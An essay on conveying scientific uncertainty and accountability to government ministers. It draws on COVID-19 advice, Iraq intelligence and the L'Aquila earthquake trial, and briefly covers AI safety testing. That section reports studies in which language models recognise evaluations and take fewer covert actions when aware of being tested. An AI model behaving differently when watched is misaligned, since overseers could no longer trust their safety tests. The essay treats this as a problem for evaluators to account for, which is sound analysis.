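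Suppose they have low confidence because they have seen only a few cases, but a week of testing would move the probability either down to 5% or up to 80%. For the average to be 30%, the lower figure has to be twice as likely as the higher one. The minister still should not pay for the precaution today. But there is a one-in-three chance that the tests will justify it, and it would then have an expected net benefit of £200 million. The option of waiting for the results is therefore worth about £67 million, and the minister should pay for the tests and prepare to act quickly. A minister who is told that something is unlikely can move on if the advisers' confidence is high, but should often find out more if it is low.

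However, waiting is not always sensible. If the week's delay meant the precaution prevented only a quarter of the loss, the precaution would bring no net benefit even at 80%, so the tests would be worth nothing to this minister.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that a single confidence rating combines the reliability of the evidence, the extent of reasonable disagreement and the chance that new information will change the estimate. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme, but they could not find the programme's other parts. The head of the CIA gave President George W. Bush the judgement with low confidence, and Bush decided not to bomb the site. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so there was time to learn more. In 2011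 analysts were less sure that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. But they had run out of ways to check, and he might leave, so President Barack Obama ordered a raid.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials notice these differences. In 2016 they gave 223 students at the US National War College, mostly mid-career military officers, three fictional decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They randomly varied the probability (60% or 75% in the hostage case) and each of the three aspects of confidence. All four affected the officials' answers. When the fictional analysts largely agreed, officials were more willing to wait if further investigation could change the assessment (an average of 5.19 on a seven-point scale) than if it could not (4.31). When the analysts disagreed, this made little difference (5.32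 and 5.01).

Disagreement made officials want to delay even when they knew they would probably learn nothing by waiting. This should worry anyone advising on an epidemic. When advisers state their confidence, they should therefore also say whether waiting would help and, if so, by when.

### Ranges, assumptions and signs to watch for

Advisers often give a range instead of a single figure, but a range can mean several things. A statistical interval from one model covers the errors that the model allows for, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. The Omicron projections of December 2021 showed what would happen under several sets of assumptions, and nobody had said how likely it was that the truth lay within their range. A minister needs to know which kind of range they have been given, and roughly how often the advisers would expect the answer to fall outside it.

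Under PHIA's standards (2025), analysts should also separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions, and should understand what follows if an assumption is wrong. They may also point out when one assumption is the "lynchpin" of a judgement. SAGE relied on such an assumption in February 2020. According to Birch, it expected surveillance to reveal an epidemic about nine to eleven weeks before the peak. The plan to introduce restrictions gradually made sense only if that was true. If SAGE had marked the assumption as a lynchpin, even a minister with no training in epidemiology could have asked how many people Britain was testing.

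PHIA wants analysts to name, where they can, the indicators that would change their view, and to say how a judgement differs from earlier ones. A short note to a minister can hold all of this. For an imaginary new variant, it might read:

> This variant is unlikely (25% to 35%) to cause more severe illness than the last one. Our confidence in this is low because we have data on only 60 hospital patients, most of them under 40. We assume that older patients will respond in the same way. Hospital figures for the over-70s arrive on Friday. If more than one in ten of those patients needs intensive care, we will change our estimate to "likely".

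The last two sentences are probably the most useful to the minister, because they set a date for reviewing the decision and make it harder for anyone to reinterpret the estimate afterwards.

### What readers make of the words

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have tested for years whether people understand the IPCC's scale of probability words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and say what numerical probability each word meant. The readers' answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had the definitions to hand.

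In a larger 2014 study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues surveyed 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC authors had intended. Asking about the intended meaning should have kept most people's own opinions about climate change out of their answers.

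People read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but most participants put it at around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. Printing the numbers beside the words improved understanding considerably, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of answers that matched the IPCC's meaning.

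A minister who made the same mistake would take strong warnings too lightly and worry too much about remote dangers. A table of definitions at the back of a report would help only a little. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which reviews this research, notes that giving readers the conversion table only slightly reduced the inconsistency. The guidance also reports that the whole literature criticises using words alone.

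Better-chosen words help somewhat. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from the meanings people already gave to each term. Readers understood these better than the scales then in use at the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. PHIA's current yardstick also draws on academic research and aims to match an average reader's understanding. Even so, it is safest to put the number next to the word.

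### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advisers may worry that admitting how much they don't know will make a minister, or the public, stop listening. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

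The researchers pooled the four experiments and found that the verbal statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect, while the numerical range reduced it by only 0.15. The verbal statement also slightly lowered trust in the people who produced the figure, but the range had almost no effect on it. In October 2019, the researchers ran a further test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the first group did.

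The experiments were not quite a fair test of verbal uncertainty, because "somewhat higher or lower" gives the reader no idea of the limits. They show that vague admissions of doubt do more damage than precise ones, but not that a well-defined phrase would do as much damage as a vague one. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a newer and larger study, found similar results for COVID-19 statistics, a subject that people cared about more. Among the 10,519 people surveyed, a numerical range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the number's source.

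### Officials given words or numbers

PHIA uses words because it believes a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that rarely come from quantitative data. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this reasonable concern directly in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, officials who see them should be more willing to take risks and less interested in gathering more information.

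The researchers gave 208 national security officials three fictional proposals, for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a foreign army. A randomly chosen half read the probabilities in words, such as "likely", and the others read them as numbers, such as "65 percent". A second group of 199 officials read only the hostage case, and 1,458 members of the public did the full exercise online.

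| Group | Effect of numbers on support for action (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Main group of officials | Fell by 0.10, which could easily be chance |
| Second group of officials | Fell from 5.33 to 4.52 |
| Online participants | Fell by 0.45 |

Numbers made two of the three groups more cautious and none of them bolder overall. In the second group of officials, support for waiting to gather more information also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11, possibly because people had taken "likely" to mean more than 65% and learned the true odds from the number. That would also be a good reason to use numbers.

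However, in a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, participants who had to estimate probabilities in numbers for 35 questions about foreign affairs were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words. This was especially true of those who were poor at the task to begin with. An adviser may therefore do well to give ministers numbers but have colleagues check them first.

Officials badly need such checks, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made over 63,000 estimates on questions such as whether NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.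 Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence modestly but clearly improved officials' estimates.

These were quick answers to a survey, whereas careful written assessments can be underconfident. Friedman cites an analysis that found this pattern across 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. Review by colleagues may reduce the overconfidence of a first impression, sometimes by too much.

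None of these experiments tested serving ministers. The findings about understanding probably apply best to ministers, because most are laypeople in science and because officials and the public made similar mistakes in Friedman's work. Officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys. The findings on trust are a weaker guide. A reader of BBC News sees one article by a stranger, whereas a minister in a crisis may meet the same adviser every day, ask questions and remember which estimates turned out to be wrong. The trust experiments also dealt with facts about the past and present, while ministers mostly want to know what will happen next.

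### How caveats disappear

Even a well-written caveat can be lost when advice is summarised several times before it reaches a minister. The best-known British failure involved the intelligence on Iraqi weapons that the government used to make its case for war. In 2004 the Butler Review, led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that ministers and officials had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

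In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee described its information on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". In early September it still warned that intelligence was limited and that much of its paper relied on judgement. The dossier that the government published later that month used many of the committee's conclusions but did not make these warnings clear, which Butler called a serious weakness. In the foreword, Tony Blair, the prime minister, stated that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

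An intelligence report, which had reached London at second hand, indicated that Iraqi forces could have chemical or biological munitions ready to fire within 45 minutes. Analysts thought this probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not say so. Some newspapers told readers that Iraq could attack British bases in Cyprus within 45 minutes. Butler concluded that the dossier should not have included the claim without explaining what it referred to.

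Freedman recounts that some specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff had objected that the draft was too confident, though they did not dispute its general direction. Their chief, who sat on the Joint Intelligence Committee, did not think the concerns serious enough to reopen a text the committee had agreed. According to Butler, the specialists had heard that a further secret report settled the matter, but they were not allowed to see it. The intelligence service later withdrew that report as unreliable.

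Qualifications can be lost without anyone being dishonest. An official who cuts ten pages to one will naturally keep the conclusions and drop the qualifications, and the next official, working from that page, cannot restore them. SAGE's advice faced the same risk on its way to COBR.

After the Butler Review, the government created the post that became PHIA, partly to raise analytical standards. The yardstick helps to protect a caveat because it makes the uncertainty part of the claim. An official can easily delete a paragraph headed "limitations", but has to change the meaning of "it is unlikely (25% to 35%, low confidence)" to make it sound certain. The specialists who wrote the original should also check the final summary. They should insist on keeping the qualifications that could change the decision, but cannot expect to keep them all, since a minister will stop reading a page that hedges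 every sentence.

### Reasonable worst cases

British emergency planning relies heavily on the *reasonable worst case*, a severe but plausible scenario that officials use for planning rather than as a forecast. In early March 2020, SAGE's version assumed that 80% of the population would catch the virus over about nine weeks and that 1% of those infected would die. This would have meant about 520,000 more deaths than normal within three months.

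Birch found no precise standard for what made a worst-case scenario "reasonable". A minister could not tell whether the scenario had a one in five or a one in 500 chance of happening, and so could not compare that chance with a threshold for action. The label can also give false comfort. The government's 2017 National Risk Register estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu could kill up to 100 people, but COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 in the UK.

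Birch accepts reasonable worst cases for what he calls operational planning, such as deciding how much equipment to buy. If a hospital prepares for 1,000 patients and only 300 arrive, it has wasted some money but can treat them all. He objects that SAGE also let the worst case guide its choice of strategy, where preparing for the worst can leave a country badly placed for a milder outcome.

SAGE had expected suppression in the spring to lead to something worse in the autumn, because its scenario assumed that no vaccine, effective treatment or working contact tracing system would arrive in time. Planning for this worst case made suppression look pointless, even though it was the better strategy. If even one of those assumptions was too pessimistic, suppression would buy time for something that could save many lives. Vaccination began in Britain that December.

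The scenario was also too optimistic in places. SAGE assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nobody took precautions. A study in *The Lancet* in January had estimated 2.7, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had suggested between 4.7 and 6.6. Birch argues that a worst case should be pessimistic in every relevant respect, because otherwise reality can be worse in the respect that planners overlooked.

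Birch recognises a problem with this. If five independent assumptions each have a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as the planners suppose, the chance that all five are that bad is one in 100,000, and few ministers would pay to prepare for something so unlikely. In practice, bad outcomes often occur together, so the true chance would be higher, but it might still be tiny. A better method is to change one assumption at a time and see which changes would alter the strategy. In February 2020 this would have drawn attention to the speed of transmission and the prospects for a vaccine.

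The Covid Inquiry reached a similar view in the first volume of its report, published in July 2024, which covered preparations before the pandemic. It recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single reasonable worst cases. Birch likewise wants strategy to allow for more hopeful possibilities as well as severe ones.

Worst-case scenarios also cause trouble when they reach the public. At the press conference on 31 October 2020 where Johnson announced England's second lockdown, Vallance showed a chart in which one model reached about 4,000 deaths a day. The scenario was several weeks old, and actual deaths were already well below what it projected. The UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, criticised the government for not publishing the data and assumptions promptly. Critics could use the chart to attack the whole case for a lockdown,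 even though that case did not depend on the scenario.

### Consensus statements and dissent

Ministers usually receive an agreed view because they cannot settle a dispute between two epidemiologists and may have to decide that afternoon. SPI-M, SAGE's modelling group, therefore produced *consensus statements*. To estimate the reproduction number *R*, several teams ran their own models, often on different data, then met to compare results and agree a range in which the true value very probably lay. Statisticians at a government defence laboratory later helped by combining the estimates mathematically. For broader questions, the members discussed the evidence and recorded what they agreed. On 2 March 2020, for instance, SPI-M reported that sustained transmission in the UK was "highly likely".

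Using several models protects ministers from one team's mistake, but it protects them much less when the teams share data or assumptions, because they may then all make the same mistake. In March 2020 the modellers were all working with figures that were several days old, so their agreement on the epidemic's timing was weaker evidence than it looked.

A consensus estimate can also hide a useful minority view. Suppose nine teams put *R* between 1.1 and 1.3 and a tenth puts it at 1.8. A combined range of 1.1 to 1.4 may be the best single summary, but a minister would want to know that one competent team expected much faster growth, and whether it had noticed something the others had missed. Birch notes that SPI-M published its consensus statements but not its minutes, so outsiders could not easily tell when a statement had hidden a minority view.

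*Groupthink* is the tendency of a close group to stop questioning its shared beliefs. In its 2024 volume, the Covid Inquiry found that groupthink had often undermined the advice on preparing for a pandemic in the years before 2020, when planners concentrated on influenza. Advisers had too little freedom to express dissent and faced too little challenge from outside, and ministers did not hear a broad enough range of scientific opinion. In 2021, two House of Commons committees had reached a similar conclusion about the first months of the pandemic. They saw a degree of groupthink between scientists and ministers, which had made both less open to approaches that were working in other countries.

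Freedman points out that a committee's agreed view may be that of its loudest or most senior members. On Iraq, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service had a stake in the belief that the weapons existed, because his service's sources supported it. When UN inspectors found little, the Joint Intelligence Committee already had the explanation that Iraq was good at hiding things. Consensus can also make advice too timid, because members may weaken a clear warning until everyone can accept it.

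The Inquiry recommended the regular use of *red teams*, groups of outsiders whose job is to find weaknesses in a plan or an assessment. A red team on SAGE's advice in early March 2020 might have asked why countries in East Asia were suppressing the virus if suppression was bound to fail. But red teams are easy to ignore, because everyone knows their job is to disagree, and they take time that advisers may not have. It also matters who chooses them. When Johnson heard from critics of lockdown in September 2020, the meeting gave him opposing experts to choose between but did not systematically test SAGE's reasoning. The government could avoid some of these problems by appointing a small red team before a crisis and giving it the same data as the main group and perhaps a day to respond.

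Recording dissent takes less effort and is probably more useful. The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment already requires analysts to tell readers about significant unresolved differences between departments. American intelligence estimates also record dissent, but this does not guarantee that anyone will pay attention. In 2002 the State Department formally disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and the Bush administration used the claim anyway.

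Dissent helped more in the search for bin Laden. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how Obama asked his advisers for the probability that bin Laden was in the compound. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell said that the team had been encouraged by recent successes, whereas he remembered how circumstantial evidence had misled analysts on Iraq. Averaging the two figures would have hidden the reason for the disagreement, which was the most useful part of the advice. A dissenting note should therefore give the minority's own estimate, the assumption that accounts for the difference and any evidence that could settle the disagreement.

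### What is different about evidence from AI tests

Unlike epidemiologists in an outbreak, institutes that test AI models can repeat an experiment hundreds of times. But they face unusual problems in interpreting the results, and a precise score can make their evidence look stronger than it is.

Tests may understate what a model can do, because its performance depends on the instructions, software tools and computing time that testers give it. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a cyberattack, and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 50 attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. An official shortening a brief could easily change "We found no evidence that the model can do this" to "the model cannot do this", which is a much stronger claim. Testers should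 report how many attempts they made and with what resources, and estimate how much a determined attacker could add.

Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to separate test transcripts from records of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that this affects results, because models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

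This matters most for tests of whether a model behaves safely. If a model behaves well in 500 tests that it can recognise as tests, another 500 of the same kind should not add much confidence about how it behaves elsewhere. An institute could therefore report that serious misbehaviour is "unlikely" but that it has low confidence in this estimate. More realistic tests, or checks on the model's internal workings, would raise that confidence more than extra trials would.

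A model's high test score also does not by itself show that it could help someone cause harm. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) asks difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices, found that about 5% of those with AI models completed a set of core laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. A minister who saw only the test scores might therefore overestimate how easily a novice with a chatbot could do dangerous virology.

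The models in the trial may still have been useful. Novices who used them did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Too few people finished the whole set of tasks for the trial to detect a modest benefit. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

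An adviser who wants to estimate the risk to the public from a model's test score has to judge whether the model would help a real person, whether that person could finish the work, whether they would want to cause harm and whether existing defences would fail. If each step has a probability between 50% and 90%, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 6% to 66%. An institute should show ministers this chain and mark which steps it has measured and which it has only assumed. Ministers can then decide whether to ask for another test of the model, a trial with real users or an intelligence assessment of who might want to misuse it.

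## Who answers for a decision that turns out wrong?

A minister can receive a careful forecast, with its uncertainty properly stated, and still make a decision that ends in disaster. The minister answers for that decision, even if it was to wait. Advisers answer for being competent and candid, and for giving a warning while there is still time to act on it. Officials answer for the process, which means making sure that the right advice reaches the minister before the decision and that someone records the reasons for it.

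| Who | Who can hold them to account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Parliament, voters, public inquiries | Ministers have often left office before anyone establishes the facts |
| Adviser | Fellow scientists, inquiries and, very rarely, courts | Outsiders cannot judge advice that stays private |
| Official | Senior civil servants, auditors, parliamentary committees | Nobody can check a discussion that nobody recorded |

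Parliament can question a minister within days, but the governing party usually has a majority. Voters have to judge a whole government at once. Inquiries are more thorough but much slower. Hallett's report on the decisions of March 2020 came out in November 2025, more than two years after Johnson left the House of Commons. By law, a British public inquiry cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry will monitor whether governments carry out its recommendations, but cannot force them to. It found that the cabinet was "often sidelined", so ministers shared formal responsibility for decisions they had hardly discussed.

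Advisers mostly risk their reputations. A doctor such as Whitty could in principle lose the right to practise, but a modeller has no licence to lose. Officials must follow more rules, especially about money, but these are easy to neglect in a crisis. In Sweden, an official commission found the government's records of its crisis work poor and called for substantial improvement.

### A bad decision and a bad outcome

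Sweden's Corona Commission (2022) set out a fair test for judging anyone in a crisis. It asked what the person knew, or should have known, at the time. Because the test includes what they should have known, a minister can't plead ignorance of something that one obvious question would have revealed.

The minister described earlier would pay for a precaution only if the chance of an outbreak was above 40%. The advisers say 30%, with good evidence, and the minister decides not to pay. Given the minister's threshold, that decision is right, but an outbreak will still happen three times in ten. If ten ministers made the same choice in independent emergencies, about three of them would probably face an inquiry. A minister who ignored an 80% warning and was lucky would have made a bad decision, but probably nobody would investigate it.

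An adviser's estimate of a 30% chance of an outbreak is also not wrong just because the outbreak happened. Colleagues can check a long series of such estimates against events, but for a single estimate they have to ask whether competent scientists with the same data would have said something similar. People who already know the outcome are bad at judging this, because the outcome seems to have been obvious all along. A note made at the time is therefore much more useful than anyone's memory of what they thought.

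### The L'Aquila earthquake

The best-known attempt to punish scientists for their advice was in Italy. By the spring of 2009, people in L'Aquila, a city in the central mountains, had felt small tremors for months. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming them with predictions of a major earthquake, which geologists dismissed as unsound. On 30 March a stronger tremor, of magnitude 4.1, shook the city. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, then ordered the government's expert committee on major risks to meet there the next day.

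Bertolaso had already decided what the meeting should achieve. In a phone call quoted in Blitz Quotidiano's *Plachiamo gli imbecilli*, he told a regional politician that the meeting would immediately silence "any imbecile" and calm speculation and worry. He also called it a "media operation", according to Physics Today's *Italian official who managed earthquake risk study to stand trial*.

Three seismologists, a volcanologist and two earthquake engineers attended, together with Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. Their main conclusion, according to Eos, was that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out. But a few hours before the meeting, De Bernardinis had recorded a television interview in which he said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. The interview aired after the meeting, according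 to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, so viewers could easily take it for the experts' conclusion. Prosecutors later argued that a press conference by De Bernardinis and the volcanologist, Franco Barberi, had been just as reassuring.

At 3.32 on the morning of 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 wrecked L'Aquila and killed 309 people. Many families there traditionally went outdoors after a strong tremor. Relatives of some of the dead said the official reassurances had persuaded their families to stay in bed.

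In October 2012, after a 13-month trial, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had asked for. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and wrote that science was "not being put on trial for not having succeeded in predicting" it, as UPI (2013) reported. Many scientists wrongly believed that the court had convicted their colleagues for failing to predict the earthquake, and people still often tell the story that way.

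Prosecutors accused the committee of assessing the risk carelessly and giving people vague and misleading information about it. The committee had said in its minutes that the tremors were "extremely unlikely" to grow stronger. According to Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the court reasoned in a judgment of almost 1,000 pages that if nobody can predict an earthquake, nobody can predict that there won't be one, so the experts had no basis for sounding certain that the tremors were harmless.

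Billi also had to decide whether the reassurance had caused any deaths. For each victim, the court asked relatives how the person had behaved in earlier tremors, whether they knew the committee's conclusions, and whether they had then changed their habits. It excluded some deaths, including that of an elderly woman who used to sleep near her front door during tremors so that she could get out quickly. Her roof fell too suddenly for this to have saved her. Billi held the defendants responsible for 29 deaths.

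The appeal court overturned most of this in November 2014. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, reported the three judges' reasons. They agreed that official reassurances had led some victims to stay indoors, but blamed De Bernardinis alone. He had spread the idea that small tremors made a large one less likely, which the judges found the scientists had never discussed. They also held that Billi should have judged the scientists by the science of 2009, not by loosely worded legal duties. By that standard, they said, there had been no reason to think that the tremors raised the risk.

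This last point is disputed. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist at the University of Bologna who was by then on the same committee, told Cartlidge that no major earthquake follows a swarm of tremors 99 times out of 100, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign. A 1% chance sounds like good news to an official deciding whether to evacuate a city, but it may be ample reason for a family in an old stone house to avoid most of the danger by spending a cold night in the car. Families who were told there was "no danger" lost the chance to make that choice, which they would have kept if they had been told "unlikely, but we cannot exclude it".

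The appeal judges upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court cleared the six scientists for good on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from the national institute of geophysics (INGV). Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. A separate court acquitted Bertolaso of manslaughter the following year, according to ANSA's *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial* (2016).

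The acquittals seem right as criminal law, but they don't mean the scientists set a good example. Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that their analysis was technically correct but that scientists must still take responsibility for how people hear it. If any of the experts saw the interview in the six days between the meeting and the earthquake, they should at least have made a short public correction. The worst fault was probably in the process, because the department's head had chosen the message before the experts met, and no court convicted anyone for that.

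### Could it happen in Britain?

The Italian convictions made British government scientists worry about their own legal liability. *Scientific advice to government*, a Government Office for Science note on the subject, suggests that the risk to an honest adviser is small. Anyone suing for negligence has to show that the scientist owed a duty of care to them individually, or to a defined group that included them. Advice to a whole country rarely creates such a duty. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a claim by a Bangladeshi man with arsenic poisoning against a British research council. The council had surveyed local water without testing for arsenic, but it had no responsibility for his drinking water. The courts did find a body liable when a particular aircraft it had certified as airworthy crashed.

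Even an adviser who owes a duty of care need only show the skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession. Following a respected minority opinion can meet this standard if the opinion is logically defensible. In England, a conviction for gross negligence manslaughter requires a jury to find the negligence so bad that it amounts to a crime.

It is probably good that advisers are so unlikely to end up in court. The Edinburgh seismologist Ian Main said after the appeal that fear of prosecution would discourage honest opinions. It would also lead advisers to warn ministers too often, since nobody goes to prison for a warning that proves unnecessary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends that governments define advisers' legal role and potential liability in advance. A volunteer on SAGE, who may have joined at a few hours' notice, could reasonably ask for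 that.

### Sweden's expert agency

British ministers said they followed their scientists, but in Sweden a scientific agency actually led the response for most of 2020. Swedish agencies have considerable independence, and the constitution bars ministers from interfering in how they decide individual cases. The Public Health Agency, whose state epidemiologist Anders Tegnell became famous abroad, relied mainly on advice that people followed voluntarily. Shops, restaurants and schools for younger children stayed open.

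The Corona Commission found that the agency led the response until at least November 2020, without objection from the government. The government issued the regulations the agency requested, essentially without delay. In April the government put a "strategy" on its website, but it was very general and ministers had never formally adopted it. Because the agency covers all of public health, it weighed infection against other harms before it sent ministers a proposal. The agency's director-general alone had final responsibility for that judgement.

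The commission thought the government should have led every part of the response from the start, because citizens can call to account "their government, but not a government agency". The commission did not accept that Sweden's tradition of independent agencies had made this impossible, because the government had quite far-reaching powers over its agencies and had taken charge of the economic response within weeks.

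The commission divided the blame for the slow start. It held the director-general responsible for measures that were too few and too late. It blamed regional authorities, among others, for delays in testing. It held the government ultimately responsible for accepting the agency's assessments largely without question. On 8 October 2020, for instance, ministers received information that pointed to a worse autumn than the agency's worst-case scenario. The commission thought they should have acted immediately and done more than the agency recommended.

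There is a serious case for the Swedish arrangement. Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe over 2020 and 2021. The commission judged the voluntary approach "fundamentally correct" and was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. The agency argued that it had to take all aspects of public health into account, according to Bloomberg News' *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation's Initial Response* (2022). Unlike SAGE's modellers, it had a duty to consider the wider effects on health. A legally independent agency may also be better than a nervous cabinet at resisting pressure to copy neighbouring countries. Ministers also stayed involved. Senior officials met the agency's head almost daily, and the commission explicitly declined to accuse the government of abdicating.

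But much of this is a defence of the strategy, not of the arrangement. Speaking to The Local, Lena Hallengren, the health minister, welcomed the finding that the basic approach had been right. Ministers could have heard from scientists who disagreed with that approach, still chosen it, and defended it as their own decision. The good overall figures also include the spring of 2020, when Sweden's death rate was at times among the highest in Europe and the virus spread through many care homes. The agency had counted on protecting older people, which the commission described as more of a hope than a plan. A minister who had to answer for the results might have asked how that protection would work.

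The commission's argument from democracy is sound, but voting is a slow and imprecise way to hold anyone to account for a decision. By the time the commission delivered its final report in February 2022, Stefan Löfven, who was prime minister in 2020, and the agency's director-general had both left their posts.

### How written directions work

Britain already has a procedure that shows when a minister has overruled an official, but it applies to public money. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* gives accounting officers four tests for a proposal. The spending must have legal and parliamentary authority, meet high standards of public conduct, offer good value for money, and be feasible.

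If a proposal fails a test, the accounting officer first tries to change it. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer must ask for a *written direction*, a formal instruction to proceed, and then carry it out "without further ado". The accounting officer also sends the exchange to the public auditor and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and normally publishes it promptly. The minister then answers for whether the money was well spent, though a direction cannot legalise an unlawful act.

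The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 directions in 2020, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. One concerned Eat Out to Help Out. Officials warned Sunak in a note of 3 July, HM Treasury's *Eat Out to Help Out scheme* (2020), that Jim Harra, the head of the tax authority, would probably ask for a direction. Harra asked for one four days later, on the eve of the announcement, in *COVID-19 "Eat Out to Help Out" (EOHO) Scheme* (2020). He could not tell how many people would have eaten out anyway, so he could not conclude that the scheme was good value. He added that it was "entirely appropriate" for Sunak to decide to proceed in an emergency.

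The exchange worked as it should, in that Harra recorded a doubt without accusing anyone and Sunak remained free to take the risk. The BBC's *Tax boss questions value of Rishi Sunak's job bonus* pointed out that the chancellor had done nothing wrong. But Harra's letter does not assess the risk of infection. It describes public nervousness about restaurants as an obstacle to recovery, and lists changing "social behaviours that may have become entrenched during the pandemic" as one of the scheme's aims. An epidemiologist would have wanted to discuss that aim. The rules required Harra to consider the taxpayer's money, but nobody had a similar duty to consider the scheme's effect on infections.

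Ministerial directions are also not always published promptly, and some may never be published. According to the government's own list, *Ministerial Directions*, there has been a presumption since 2011 that directions are published, but most of those about COVID-19 did not appear within the usual few days. In *Ministerial Powers*, a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Murray (2026) declined to reveal whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024.

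### Should directions cover scientific advice?

Grant and Blick, two academics at King's College London, proposed extending the procedure to science. If the government went against SAGE's advice, the Chief Medical Officer or the Government Chief Scientific Adviser could ask for a ministerial direction that made this explicit. They argued that this would keep advisers from being used as human shields and leave responsibility with politicians. Principles that the government adopted in 2010 already ask ministers to explain publicly why they have departed from scientific advice, but ministers face little consequence if they don't, whereas a direction would at least leave a signed and dated record.

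The table shows what such a document might have looked like in September 2020, when Johnson did not adopt a circuit breaker. The advice and the decision are real, and the reasons are those he gave in October, but the objection and the review date are invented.

| Part of the record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Advice, 21 September | Infections may be doubling every seven days. A package of measures is needed to reverse this, and a short lockdown is first on the shortlist |
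| Uncertainty | SAGE is surer that a package is needed than it is about the effect of each measure |
| Decision, 22 September | People should work from home if they can, and pubs and restaurants must close at 10pm. No short lockdown |
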